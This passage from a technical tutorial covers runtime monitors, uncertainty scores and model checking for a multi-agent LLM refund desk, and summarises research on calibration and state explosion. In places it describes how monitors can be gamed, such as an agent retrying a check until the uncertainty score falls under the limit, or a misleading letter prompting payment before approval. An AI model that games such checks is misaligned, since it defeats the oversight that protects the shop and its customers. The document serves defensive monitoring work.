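| Token log-probability | Token probabilities, which not every provider supplies | One run | Whether a fluent answer is true |
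| Agreement between samples | Text output | One run per sample | Mistakes that the model repeats in every sample |
| Semantic entropy | Text output and a way to compare meanings | One run per sample, plus the comparisons | The same repeated mistakes |
| Conformal prediction set | Any of several scores, plus cases with known answers | That of the underlying score | The chance of error on one particular request |
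| Stated confidence | Text output | Very little beyond the answer | Errors that the model does not recognise |

Comparing meanings is harder for actions than for sentences. Lin and colleagues note that two different database queries may return the same result, and identical tool calls may return different results if the environment changes between them.

The scores also have different scales. The same ten samples give 0.2 by agreement and 0.50 by semantic entropy, so the approval is within the shop's limit of 0.3 by the first score and over it by the second. Objective 3 therefore has to name the score it uses.

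### Objective 3 as a transition condition

Let u be the uncertainty score attached to an *approve* event. A monitor for one request then needs four states: *clear*, *held*, *referred* and *broken*. It starts in *clear* and uses these transitions:

| State | Event and condition | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| clear | approve, with u ≤ 0.3 | clear |
| clear | approve, with u > 0.3 or no score | held |
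| held | handover | referred |
| held | pay | broken |
| referred | approve, with u > 0.3 or no score | held |

Every other event leaves the state unchanged. This stricter translation of objective 3 requires the handover to come after the uncertain approval. The next table compares a run in which the approval is scored 0.2 with two runs in which it is scored 0.4.

| Event | Score 0.2 | Score 0.4, no handover | Score 0.4, with handover |
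| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| request | clear | clear | clear |
| check | clear | clear | clear |
| approve | clear | held | held |
| handover | – | – | referred |
| pay | clear | broken | referred |

A missing score counts as high, because a program that only tested whether u > 0.3 might treat a missing value as false and let the payment through.

A later approval with a score of 0.2 doesn't release a held request either. Otherwise, the agent could repeat the check until it got a low score. If each new attempt had a 25% chance of scoring below the limit, the agent would have a 58% chance of getting at least one such score in three more attempts.

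### Calibration and the choice of threshold

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual error rate. For example, 20% of approvals scored 0.2 should be wrong. Engineers often measure the gap with the expected calibration error. They group answers by score, compare each group's average score with its actual error rate, and average the differences, weighting each group by its size.

This average can be small even when some scores are far too low. Suppose 90 approvals have a score of 0.1 and nine of them are wrong, while ten have a score of 0.25 and six are wrong. The expected calibration error is only 0.035, but all ten approvals in the smaller group are under the limit of 0.3 and pass, even though most are wrong.

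A calibrated score can also be uninformative. If 10% of approvals are wrong, a program that scores every approval 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but never identifies a doubtful one. Engineers also need to measure how well the scores rank wrong approvals above right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a wrong approval scores higher than a right one. Cho and colleagues also used it for their failure predictions.

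With a calibrated score, the threshold follows from the costs. Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop 40 euros, a review by a person costs 12 euros, and the reviewer always decides correctly. Paying without a review has an expected loss of 40u euros, so a review is worthwhile when

u > 12 / 40 = 0.3

For a refund of 400 euros, the threshold would be 0.03. A fixed limit of 0.3 is therefore too lax for expensive items.

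The calculation covers a single decision. In a longer run, two situations with the same risk may need different responses because one mistake is easy to undo and the other isn't. A doubtful payment, for example, can't wait for correction the way a doubtful note in the case file can. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the expected benefit of intervening now with that of continuing.

Scores can also lose their calibration when the mix of customers changes. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) cites research showing that how a score relates to the actual outcome depends on how common each outcome is. Suppose the share of unsound approvals rises from 10% to 30% during a wave of fraud, while sound and unsound cases each look the same as before. By Bayes' rule, an approval that still scores 0.2 now has a 49% chance of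 being wrong, up from 20%.

### Confident errors in long runs

Lin and colleagues tested whether agents' stated confidence stays calibrated during a run. At every step, they asked each agent for its confidence in the current action and for the probability that the whole task would succeed. Two models had at most six steps to answer each HotpotQA question, which requires combining facts from several pages. Two others did simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps.

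The table gives the average predicted probability of success minus the actual success rate. Positive values mean overconfidence.

| Model | Task | Early in the run | Late in the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four models were overconfident late in the run, though Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 observations. This is partly because successful runs often end early, so most of the runs still going are in trouble. The agents didn't lower their forecasts enough to reflect this.

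In ALFWorld, a predictor that used only the step number ranked runs better than the agents' own forecasts did, with an AUROC of 0.76 versus 0.53 for Qwen and 0.77 versus 0.29 for Llama. Llama's 0.29 is below 0.5, which means its stated confidence tended to be higher in the runs that failed. For Gemini on HotpotQA, stated confidence ranked runs better than the step number did but was much worse calibrated. A shop would have to make this comparison with runs from its own desk.

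The researchers then adjusted Llama's forecasts to match actual success rates. This reduced the calibration error from 0.65 to less than 0.001, but the adjusted forecast was nearly the same for every run. The method could change the gaps between forecasts but not reorder them, and the original ranking was poor.

The agents also made errors with high confidence. At the first wrong action in ALFWorld, average confidence in that action was 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama. These correspond to uncertainty scores of 0.14 and 0.16, so a limit of 0.3 would miss a typical first error. The agents later regained the lost progress in about 60% of these runs, but completed only 10% and 8% of the tasks, largely because the detour had used up their steps.

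Asking the agent to think longer may not help. Lin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lacombe and colleagues in which longer reasoning could make final answers less well calibrated. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead proposes estimating confidence from the token log-probabilities of the whole run, because the final action alone contains little of the run's history.

Training can improve the forecasts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent on recorded runs, rewarding it when its confidence at each step matched the final outcome. AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three simulated environments. Most of the gain came from recognising tasks the agent would fail. Distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task remained harder. At the refund desk, such a score might identify difficult letters but not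 which retry had gone wrong.

### Combining scores across agents

If a case passes through five steps and each is 95% reliable, the reliability of the whole case depends on whether the errors coincide:

| Relationship between errors | Probability that all five steps succeed |
| --- | --- |
| Never in the same case | 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 75% |
| Independent | 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% |
| Always in the same cases | 95% |

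For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the formula is

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With two steps at 95% and ρ = 0.5, the result is 92.6%, compared with 90.3% if they are independent. For longer chains, correlations between pairs of steps are not enough to determine the result.

In the ALFWorld runs, Lin and colleagues found that Qwen's errors tended to occur together. Multiplying its actual success rates for the first 20 steps therefore gave too low an estimate of the share of runs with no error in those steps (0.490, compared with an actual 0.622). Multiplying *stated* confidences can give too high an estimate, because every step's overconfidence enters the product. In a test with chains of four questions, the effect of overconfidence was about ten times as large as the effect of correlation between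 errors.

Other summaries can hide a weak step. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers the last confidence, the lowest and the average. If the intake agent's confidence is 0.99, the checking agent's is 0.60 and the paying agent's is 0.99, then the last is 0.99, the lowest is 0.60 and the average is 0.86. The last value does not reflect the checking agent's doubtful approval, and the average would pass a limit of 0.7.

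Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, follow the messages instead. They estimate the chance of error in an agent's output v as

r(v) = 1 − (1 − u(v)) Π (1 − α(p, v) r(p))

Here u(v) is the agent's own uncertainty, and the product covers every earlier output p that it used. The term α(p, v) is the probability that the agent accepts p if p is wrong. Suppose the checking agent's approval has a 0.4 chance of being wrong, the paying agent's own uncertainty is 0.05, and α is 0.9. The combined value is 1 − 0.95 × 0.64, or 0.39. If the paying agent checks the approval critically and α falls to 0.2, the value is 0.13.

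The formula treats errors from different agents as independent, so it counts the same misleading letter twice if two agents pass on its claims. It also uses α, which Liu and colleagues obtain by asking the receiving agent how far it accepted the message. An agent that fails to notice an error may also misjudge how far it accepted the message.

They tested the method on four-agent systems that solved mathematics, medical and programming questions. On average, AUROC rose by 6.1% relative to the original scores. A measure of how well the scores help reject wrong answers rose by 47.6%, but many of its starting values were close to zero, which inflates relative gains. Several original scores were also near chance. In one mathematics test, combining the agents' stated confidences raised AUROC only from 0.466 to 0.501.

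*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead learns the effect of each message from recorded runs, with separate effects for correct and incorrect senders. This raised AUROC at the final agent by about 0.05 on average. Tracking risk over several steps contributed 0.03 in systems where agents work in sequence.

Correlation also matters when agents vote. Suppose three checking agents are each right 80% of the time, and approval and refusal are equally likely to be correct before the vote. If the agents decide independently and all vote for approval, the odds that approval is correct are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If two agents copied the third, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. Lin and colleagues describe a method that tests for copying by removing messages and checking whether an agent would still have voted the same way.

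### A Bayesian network for actuarial agents

*Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that predict insurance claims. A central hub coordinates four agents, which prepare data, build a predictive model, review the work and explain the results.

A Bayesian network represents events and the dependencies between them. Each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of outcomes at the nodes it depends on. In the actuarial monitor, each node represents the success of one stage. The final node has a success probability of 0.99 if the modelling, the review of the model and the explanation have all succeeded, and 0.01 otherwise. If the probability that all three succeed is 0.55, the workflow succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.55 + 0.01 × 0.45, or about 0.55.

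The inputs are average token log-probabilities. Custers and Aslansefat warn that these are not probabilities of correctness, because a language model may give a high probability to a fluent but wrong answer. Their design therefore uses a calibration function, estimated from validation runs, to convert exp(s) into a probability of success. The hub feeds these probabilities into the network as the agents work.

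One set of tests varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. With all agents at 0.2, the network estimated an 87.1% probability of success. At the default of 0.7, the estimate was 59.2%, and raising only the explanation agent's temperature to 1.2 reduced it to 42.8%. These estimates are not the share of workflows that succeeded, but they show that the monitor responds to randomness in the agents' wording.

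The main experiment used three small language models. Each completed ten runs on the original data and one on each of 20 deliberately altered datasets. The paper calls the network's scores "uncertainty", but higher values mean greater confidence.

| Model | Confidence, original data | Confidence, altered data | Alterations detected by the agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.735 | 0.734 | 45% |
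| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.551 | 0.557 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.601 | 0.583 | 90% |

The network's confidence barely changed when the data were faulty, and the most confident model detected the fewest alterations. With Qwen, the confidence score was 0.607 on the dataset with heavy errors in the claim counts, slightly higher than the average for the original data. A threshold on this score would therefore be a poor way to detect bad data.

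Custers and Aslansefat report no test of whether workflows with a score of 0.6 succeed about 60% of the time, so the effect of the calibration function is unknown. The network also uses only the final accepted output of each stage, leaving out repeated attempts and feedback loops. At the refund desk, it would treat an approval after three retries like one on the first attempt. The paper presents the network as a way to follow uncertainty through a workflow, not as proof that the output is correct.

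### Tracking probabilities for hidden states

The scores so far require a monitor that can detect with certainty whether there was an approval. If the checking agent writes in free text, the monitor may have to infer this. It can keep a probability for every possible state and update these probabilities after each message. This approach uses a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain whose current state the observer cannot see directly.

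Let b(s) be the current probability of state s. After message o, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) Σ P(s, s′) b(s) / Z

The sum runs over all states s. P(s, s′) is the learned transition probability, and O(o | s′) is the probability of receiving such a message in state s′. Z is the total for all states before division, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

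Suppose the request was certainly in *checking*, and the checking agent then writes "Fine by me". With invented figures, the update is:

| State | Before reading the message | Probability of such a message | Product | After reading it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| approved | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.180 | 0.93 |
| refused | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| checking | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.05 |

Z is 0.193. If the paying agent sent the money now, the probability of violating objective 1 would be about 7%. A monitor that kept only the most likely state would report "holds" and lose this information.

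The 7% chance that the agent has not approved the request is separate from the uncertainty score in objective 3, which estimates how likely an approval is to be wrong. If an approval would have a calibrated uncertainty score of 0.2, the probability that the agent has approved the request and was right to do so is 0.93 × 0.8, or about 74%.

The engineers need labelled conversations to estimate how often each message occurs in each state. More elaborate tracking doesn't always give better forecasts. In *ADE-PRF* (2026), a Kalman filter, which estimates a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, predicted a "health" score for agents less accurately than a simple exponential method. The developers designed the score and reported the results themselves, so this is only weak evidence about other systems.

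### When the right state is missing

The state probabilities in a hidden Markov model always add up to 1, even if none of the states is correct. Suppose the checking agent writes, "She wants to keep the kettle after all." If this message has a probability of 0.001 in every state, the update leaves *approved* at 0.60, *refused* at 0.30 and *checking* at 0.10. These probabilities look normal, but Z has fallen to 0.001 because the message was improbable in every state. A run of such low values is a reason to look for a missing state, such as *withdrawn*, although unusual wording can also cause them.

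Zhang, Yue and He (2026), in *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation*, include this kind of doubt in a framework for agents that interpret ultrasound images of the heart (echocardiograms). They separate uncertainty due to limited knowledge from uncertainty in the system or its surroundings. The first kind includes doubt about whether a model still applies, as when a system trained on high-resolution scans of adults receives images of children from a handheld device. Agents may also interpret the same fact differently. A general agent might treat a heart rate of 140 beats per minute as an emergency, while a paediatric agent recognises it as normal for a newborn.

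The framework gives each uncertainty its own state machine. The refund desk could use the same six states for an approval scored 0.4:

| State | Meaning at the refund desk |
| --- | --- |
| Detected | The score arrives and exceeds the limit |
| Characterized | An agent records the cause, such as an unreadable receipt |
| Mitigated | The desk asks the customer for a better photograph |
| Resolved | The new photograph settles the question |
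| Escalated | The risk remains high, so the decision goes to a person |
| Expired | The desk decides despite the remaining doubt and records that it did so |

Each record also lists the earlier uncertainties it depends on and the later ones it affects, which a bare score of 0.4 does not show. If the receipt turns out to be forged, the desk could find every decision that relied on it.

The evidence for the framework is a set of illustrative examples from the echocardiography system. The abstract claims improved reliability and easier fault diagnosis, but the paper reports no supporting experiments or measurements and leaves implementation to future work. The six states are a reasonable design for keeping records, but nobody has yet shown that they reduce errors.

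## Keep the number of states manageable

If the refund desk gave each approval one of six uncertainty states, the number of joint states for a request could grow sixfold. Most additions to a model multiply the number of states in this way, so joint states grow exponentially as a system gains agents, requests or variables. This growth is called state explosion. It is mostly not a problem for a monitor that follows one trace, but it is a problem for a program that predicts violations or verifies a design.

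### How fast the number grows

For one request, the three agents can be in 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 combinations of states. Each additional independent request multiplies the total by 36, and each yes-or-no cell in shared memory, such as "the customer has sent a photograph", doubles it. The last column of the table assumes a computer that examines a billion combinations per second.

| Model | Calculation | Combinations | Time to examine them all |
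| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One request | 3 × 4 × 3 | 36 | 36 nanoseconds |
| Ten requests | 36¹⁰ | about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 42 days |
| Ten requests and 20 memory cells | 36¹⁰ × 1,048,576 | about 3.8 × 10²¹ | about 120,000 years |

Many of these combinations can never occur. A state is reachable if the allowed transitions lead to it from the starting state. When the agents follow the planned procedure, a request can reach only seven combinations. In the first, all three agents are idle, and in the second, the intake agent is reading. In the next two, the checking agent is at *checking* or *refused*. In the last three, the checking agent is at *approved* and the paying agent is idle, at *paying* or at *paid*. Ten such requests together have 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, reachable combinations, which an ordinary computer can search.

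This smaller number assumes that no agent misbehaves. If the payment tool is always available, a misleading letter can lead the paying agent to reach *paid* while the checking agent is still at *checking*. A model that includes this behaviour needs more states, possibly all 36 per request. A harness that blocks the tool until there is an approval makes the extra states unreachable, so the desk is both safer and easier to verify.

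### Few measured counts exist

Researchers have published few state counts for language model agents, all for small models rather than systems in use. *Token Coherence* (2026) models three agents that share one artifact, such as a document. Khan counted states in the shared-memory model described earlier. For comparison, *Specification and Verification with the TLA+ Trifecta* (2022) gives counts for ordinary network nodes that exchange messages. All the counts come from the model checker TLC.

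| Source | Size of the model | Distinct states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Token Coherence* | 3 agents, 1 artifact | about 2,400 |
| Khan | 2 agents, 1 memory cell, 3 operations | 9,348,770 |
| Khan | 3 agents, 6 or 9 operations | over 150 million in each case, search unfinished |
| *Specification and Verification with the TLA+ Trifecta* | 4 nodes, at most 3 pending messages per node | 4,097 |
| *Specification and Verification with the TLA+ Trifecta* | 6 nodes, at most 3 pending messages per node | 262,145 |

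Adding two nodes to the network example increased the number of states 64-fold, or about eightfold per node. At that rate, ten nodes would have about a billion states. But the number of agents doesn't reliably predict the number of states when the models differ, because the total also depends on what a model records about each agent. Khan's model with two agents has almost 4,000 times as many states as the *Token Coherence* model with three.

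Finding a violation can take much less work than proving that there is none. In one of Khan's models, TLC found an example of stale generation after checking 2,997 to 6,126 states at all three sizes tested, and the example was only five states long. In the search of more than 150 million states, TLC was checking for a different violation and found none within ten minutes. It had not finished, so the states it had not reached could still contain that violation.

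### Growth in the model and growth in the monitor

Adding an eleventh request multiplies the number of states in the system model by 36, but the monitor for objective 1 on request A still has three states. A longer rule can add states to the monitor without changing the system model.

Two steps in the construction by Bauer and colleagues cause its doubly exponential worst case. First, translating a formula with *n* subformulas into a Büchi automaton can produce 2ⁿ states, because a state can stand for any set of subformulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy. Making the automaton deterministic then adds the second exponential, because each new state is a set of old ones. Five subformulas could therefore lead to 2⁵ = 32 states and then to 2³², or about 4.3 billion. The formulas that Bauer and colleagues tested stayed far below this bound.

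A model checker has to deal with both kinds of growth because it combines the system model with an automaton for the rule. For LTL, its running time is proportional to

M × 2^O(f)

where M is the size of the system model and f the length of the formula. The rules at the refund desk are short, so M is the problem.

### Why following one trace is cheap

For each event, a monitor looks up one transition and stores the new state. A trace of 20 events takes 20 lookups, whether the desk has 36 possible states or 36¹⁰, because the monitor never has to list states the run does not pass through. *Monitoring Hierarchical Agent-based Simulation Traces* (Herd, Miles and colleagues, 2015) makes this argument for simulations of many interacting individuals, such as people in an epidemic. These simulations are generally far too large for model checkers to verify exhaustively, but a program can still check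 individual runs.

However, the monitor has to carry forward everything it needs from past events. Herd and colleagues describe an earlier debugging method that appears to recheck the whole trace after every event. For 20 events, this means 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 event checks instead of 20.

A nondeterministic automaton can also cause extra work because one event may lead to several states. Herd and colleagues warn that the number of states a monitor must track at once may grow exponentially over time. For an ordinary finite automaton, the monitor can prevent this by merging duplicate states, so it never tracks more states than the automaton has, even if the deterministic version would have been too large to build.

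### When the whole model matters again

State explosion becomes a problem again when engineers need to know about states the current run has not reached, or when they cannot tell which state it has reached.

Verification before deployment has to cover every reachable state, since a single overlooked state could contain the violation.

Prediction requires transition probabilities. A Markov chain with 36 states for one request has at most 36² = 1,296 of them, but a joint chain for two requests has 1,296 states and up to 1.7 million probabilities. Engineers can use a separate chain for each request as long as the requests do not affect one another. Requests do affect one another if, for example, a false note about one customer misleads the agents in another customer's case.

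Tracking hidden states raises a similar problem. If requests are independent, the monitor needs 36 probabilities for each, or 360 for ten. But suppose the checking agent writes "Fine by me" while requests A and B are both open, and the monitor cannot determine which one the message refers to. Exactly one of them now has an approval, so two separate trackers would each assign a 50% probability of approval. If the desk then paid both, the trackers would calculate the probability of at least one violation as 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, although a violation is certain.

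Only a joint tracker can represent that one approval rules out the other. For ten requests, a complete joint tracker would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ probabilities, or about 29 petabytes at eight bytes each.

### What several agents add to the cost

The systematic review by Dantas and colleagues compares the computing resources that several methods need. These methods include AgentProof, which checks graphs of agent workflows before they run, and two logics. Computation tree logic (CTL) describes branching futures, for example "on every possible continuation, the desk closes the request". Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) describes what a group of agents can bring about together, for example whether the intake and paying agents could obtain a payment without the checking agent.

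| Method | Cost by size of the model | Cost by number of agents | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runtime rules (AgentSpec) | Constant per action | Not tested with more than one | Milliseconds per rule |
| LTL model checking | Model size × 2^O(formula length) | Not applicable (one agent) | 5 to 30 actions |
| Workflow graph with a rule automaton (AgentProof) | Graph size × automaton size | Single-agent workflows only | 5,000 nodes in under a second |
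| PCTL on a learned Markov chain (ProbGuard) | Polynomial in the number of states | Not tested with more than one | Two domains |
| CTL | Polynomial | PSPACE-complete | None |
| ATL, agents know the full state | Polynomial | Polynomial | None |
| ATL, agents have incomplete information | Undecidable | Undecidable | None |

The bound for CTL comes from a 2000 article by Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper and is stated in terms of the size of the agents' separate models, before they are combined. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and every known algorithm for them takes exponential time in the worst case. Checking a single agent takes polynomial time. Dantas and colleagues call the multi-agent problem strictly harder, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved.

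The ATL entry, from a 2002 article by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, is polynomial in the size of the joint model, but that model can itself grow exponentially with the number of agents. The last row relies on a 2011 result by Dima and Țiplea that no algorithm can answer every ATL question about agents if they remember everything they have observed but cannot observe the whole state. Dantas and colleagues consider this the realistic case, because language model agents do not observe one another's internal reasoning.

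None of the rows has a measured result for a growing number of agents. Dantas and colleagues found that the two verification studies of multi-agent systems in the review both reduce the system to a single machine. These are AgentVerify and a study that combines several manufacturing robots into one automaton. The untested cases matter less for a monitor at the refund desk than for a model checker, since the monitor does a constant amount of computation per event, however many agents produce the events. It is still unknown how much computation is needed to predict or verify the agents' joint behaviour.

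Dantas and colleagues also say that the number of states grows exponentially with the length of an agent's plan. This is true when each state records the full history. If the abstraction discards most of the history, the states recur and their number stays fixed. A request at the refund desk has the same 36 combinations of agent states after 2,000 events as after 20, although the number of possible traces keeps growing.

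### AgentVerify treats the language model as unpredictable

To verify a system before deployment, engineers need some description of what its language model might do. *AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) treats the surrounding software as a finite-state machine and the model as a non-deterministic oracle, which may choose any available transition. The checker follows every reply that the machine allows, regardless of how likely it is.

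At the refund desk, an oracle in *checking* might approve, refuse or restart the check. If the harness also lets it send money in that state, the model checker immediately finds a run in which payment comes before approval, however rarely a real model would do this. If the harness blocks such payments, the model checker can prove that payment never comes before approval, whatever the customer writes. Like the monitor for objective 1, this proof covers only the order of events, not whether an approval was sound.

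Fang maps events to states at three levels of detail: the category (such as memory or tools), the operation (such as reading or writing) and the particular resource. The states need enough detail to express the rules, but too much detail makes their number explode. The abstraction has about 120 states for a single test agent with 15 tools. Three such agents would have 120³ (about 1.7 million) combinations of states, not counting messages.

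The experiment used 15 synthetic scenarios with violations, each paired with a safe version. Fang reports the results as accuracy, but they are effectively the share of violations detected, because accuracy and the rate of missed violations add up to 100% in every row.

| Method | Violations detected |
| --- | --- |
| AgentVerify, analysis of the finished trace | 13 of 15 |
| Conditions checked before and after each action | 12 of 15 |
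| Runtime rules without temporal logic | 7 of 15 |
| AgentVerify, each component checked separately | 4 of 15 |
| AgentVerify, runtime monitor | 1 of 15 |

The trace analysis did best, but checking a recorded trace does not require searching all possible states. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that AgentVerify can handle state explosion. The preprint has also not been peer reviewed.

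Fang attributes the runtime monitor's poor result to its limited horizon. The monitor creates an obligation with a deadline, and many of the violations extended over more steps than the deadline allowed. This is a weakness of the chosen rules, not of runtime monitoring in general, since the monitor for objective 1 can stay in *waiting* for any number of events without using more memory.

### Use a coarser abstraction

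The simplest remedy is to leave out distinctions that the objective does not need. Objective 1 does not depend on the intake agent's state, so engineers can leave that state out of the model. This leaves 4 × 3 = 12 combinations per request and about 6.2 × 10¹⁰ for ten requests, compared with 3.7 × 10¹⁵ before. But they can then no longer check rules about the intake agent, such as one that forbids payment while it is still reading.

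It is not always obvious which distinctions are safe to drop. A method called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement can find out by trial. Suppose the engineers merge *approved* and *refused* into a single state called *decided*:

1. The model checker searches the coarse model and finds the sequence request, check, refuse, pay. The model allows it because payment is possible from *decided*.
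2. A program replays the sequence in the detailed model. There the harness permits payment only from *approved*, so the sequence is impossible and the alarm was false.
3. The program splits *decided* into *approved* and *refused*, and the search starts again.

If the replay had succeeded, the engineers would have found a real design fault. Dantas and colleagues suggest using this method for agents' plans, with little detail for low-risk actions such as reading data and more for high-risk ones. They propose this as future research and cite no trial with language model agents. The method needs a detailed model for the replay, and each refinement adds states, so the final model may still be too large.

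### Represent many states together

Symbolic representation describes a set of states with a formula or a compact graph instead of listing its members. Suppose the engineers record only two facts about each request, whether it has an approval and whether the desk has paid it. Of the four combinations, only "paid without approval" violates objective 1. Ten requests therefore have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 safe states, but a single formula describes them all:

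(¬paid₁ ∨ approved₁) ∧ … ∧ (¬paid₁₀ ∨ approved₁₀)

A binary decision diagram stores such a formula as a graph. Each node tests one variable, and identical parts of the graph appear only once. If the diagram tests both facts about each request before the next request, it has 22 nodes. If it tests all ten *paid* variables first and then all ten *approved* variables, it has 2,048 nodes, because it needs a separate branch for each possible set of paid requests. Symbolic representation loses no information, but how much space it saves depends on the system's structure and the order of the variables, and for some systems no order gives a small diagram.

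Symmetry reduction treats interchangeable parts as identical. If the ten requests follow the same rules, it may be enough to know how many are in each of the 36 combinations, without knowing which ones. The number of possible distributions is

(10 + 36 − 1)! / (10! × 35!) = 3,190,187,286

This is about 1.1 million times smaller than 36¹⁰, but still a lot to search. The reduced model no longer shows what happens to a particular request. If the engineers need to follow request A, they can keep its state separate and count the other nine together, which gives about 25.5 billion combinations.

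The requests must be interchangeable. A rule that treats refunds above 500 euros differently divides the requests into two groups, and if customers can affect one another's cases, the symmetry may not hold at all. *Token Coherence* uses symmetry to argue that its guarantees probably extend from three agents to ten, but acknowledges that this has not been verified.

Partial-order reduction avoids exploring different orders of independent events. Two events are independent if neither affects whether the other can occur and both orders lead to the same state. Checking request A and writing a log entry for request B are usually independent, so the model checker needs to try only one order.

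In an ideal case, the method greatly reduces the number of states to check. Suppose each of ten requests always goes through *request*, *check*, *approve*, *pay* and *close*. Each request then has six possible states, and the requests can overlap in any way, so there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, joint states. A single order of the 50 events passes through only 51 of them. The reduction is smaller if the checking agent can approve or refuse each request, because the model checker still has to consider both outcomes. The method also cannot skip orders that matter to the rule. With a daily payment limit, for example, paying A first may prevent the desk from paying B.

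### Check each agent separately

Assume-guarantee reasoning divides the proof among the agents. Each agent has a contract that specifies what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. For objective 1, two contracts are enough:

- The checking agent guarantees that it sends an approval message only after it has approved that request.
- The paying agent assumes that every approval message is genuine and guarantees that it pays only after receiving one for the same request.

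Together these guarantees imply objective 1, so a model checker can examine the checking agent's four states and the paying agent's three separately. With ten agents of four states each, separate checks cover 40 states instead of 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations.

The difficult part is finding contracts that are strong enough to prove the objective and that the agents fulfil. The contracts must also not depend on each other in a circle. If the checking agent assumed that every paid request was legitimate, and the paying agent assumed that every approved request was legitimate, both could fulfil their contracts without anyone reading the receipt.

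Dantas and colleagues describe this method as standard for concurrent systems, but they consider its use with language model agents an open problem. The paying agent might not wait for an approval even if its prompt tells it to, so the harness would have to enforce the contract, or a runtime monitor would have to report when an agent breaks it. The version of AgentVerify that checks components separately detected only 4 of 15 violations. That result is not encouraging, but a test on 15 synthetic scenarios cannot settle whether the approach works.

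### Explore only part of the model

A program can create each state only when a run or a search reaches it. For the run with the broken kettle, it would have created only six of the 324 combinations. Formula progression likewise avoids constructing the whole automaton in advance. However, each new state adds a small delay, and memory use is hard to predict. For a complete proof, the program still has to build every reachable state.

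Bounded search limits the size of the model, for example the number of operations, retries or pending messages. Without a limit on pending messages, even a system with a fixed number of agents can have infinitely many states. Suppose each of the refund desk's three agents can send three types of message to each of the others, using six one-way channels in total. A channel that holds up to three messages has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 possible contents, so the six together have 40⁶, or about 4.1 billion. With at most one message per channel, the number falls to 4⁶ = 4,096.

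A bounded search can miss faults beyond its limits. A search limited to two retries won't find a fault that first appears on the third. *TraceFix* (2026), which uses a model checker's counterexamples to repair agents' coordination protocols, handles this risk for messages by reporting a violation when a channel exceeds its limit, instead of leaving longer queues unchecked. Within the limits, it explores every order of events and every choice. A successful check therefore also shows that, in the model, no channel needs to hold more messages than its limit. At the refund desk, the engineers could then set the same limit in the message software.

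Statistical model checking runs a model many times with random choices and counts the violations. The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states, so the 738 runs that Hoeffding's inequality requires for an error of five percentage points are enough even for a model with 36¹⁰ states. But if one run in 10,000 contains a violation, there is a 93% chance that none of the 738 will. The method also needs a probability for every choice, and an oracle that may do anything has none. The engineers would have to estimate these probabilities from traces or run a test copy of the desk with its actual language models.

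### Run one small monitor per request

The engineers need none of these techniques to monitor the refund desk's three objectives, because each request has its own copy of a small monitor. When an event arrives, a program reads the event's request number and passes the event only to the copy for that request. The table shows two overlapping requests under objective 1.

| Event | Copy for request A | Copy for request B |
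| --- | --- | --- |
| request A | waiting | – |
| request B | waiting | waiting |
| check A | waiting | waiting |
| approve A | cleared | waiting |
| pay B | cleared | broken |
| check B | cleared | broken |
| approve B | cleared | broken |
| pay A | cleared | broken |

A single monitor covering ten requests would need a state for every combination of their positions, or 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states. For 1,000 requests, it would need about 10⁴⁷⁷. A separate copy of the monitor for each request can represent the same combinations by storing only that request's position, so memory grows in proportion to the number of requests.

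The program can treat *waiting* as the default, since it covers every request without an approval or a payment, and store only the numbers of requests that are *cleared* or *broken*. It should keep a *cleared* entry for some time after the desk closes the request, because a second payment would otherwise look like a payment without approval. That would be a false alarm under objective 1, although the shop would probably want to hear about the duplicate payment.

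Objectives 2 and 3 work the same way, with a 22-state counter per request for objective 2 and a four-state monitor per request for objective 3. All of these monitors require the correct request number on every relevant event. If an agent attaches an approval to the wrong number, one copy clears a payment that it should not, and another may raise a false alarm.

Separate copies cannot check rules that involve several requests. For example, if the desk pays 1,200 euros on each of two approved requests, both copies report "holds", although the total exceeds the daily limit of 2,000 euros. Herd and colleagues describe the same problem in simulations, where the number of infected people in a group is a property of the group, not of any one person. Their framework therefore follows individuals, groups and the whole population as separate levels of one trace.

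If amounts are in whole euros, the central monitor for this limit has 2,002 states, one for each total from 0 to 2,000 and one for *violated*, but it only has to store the current total.

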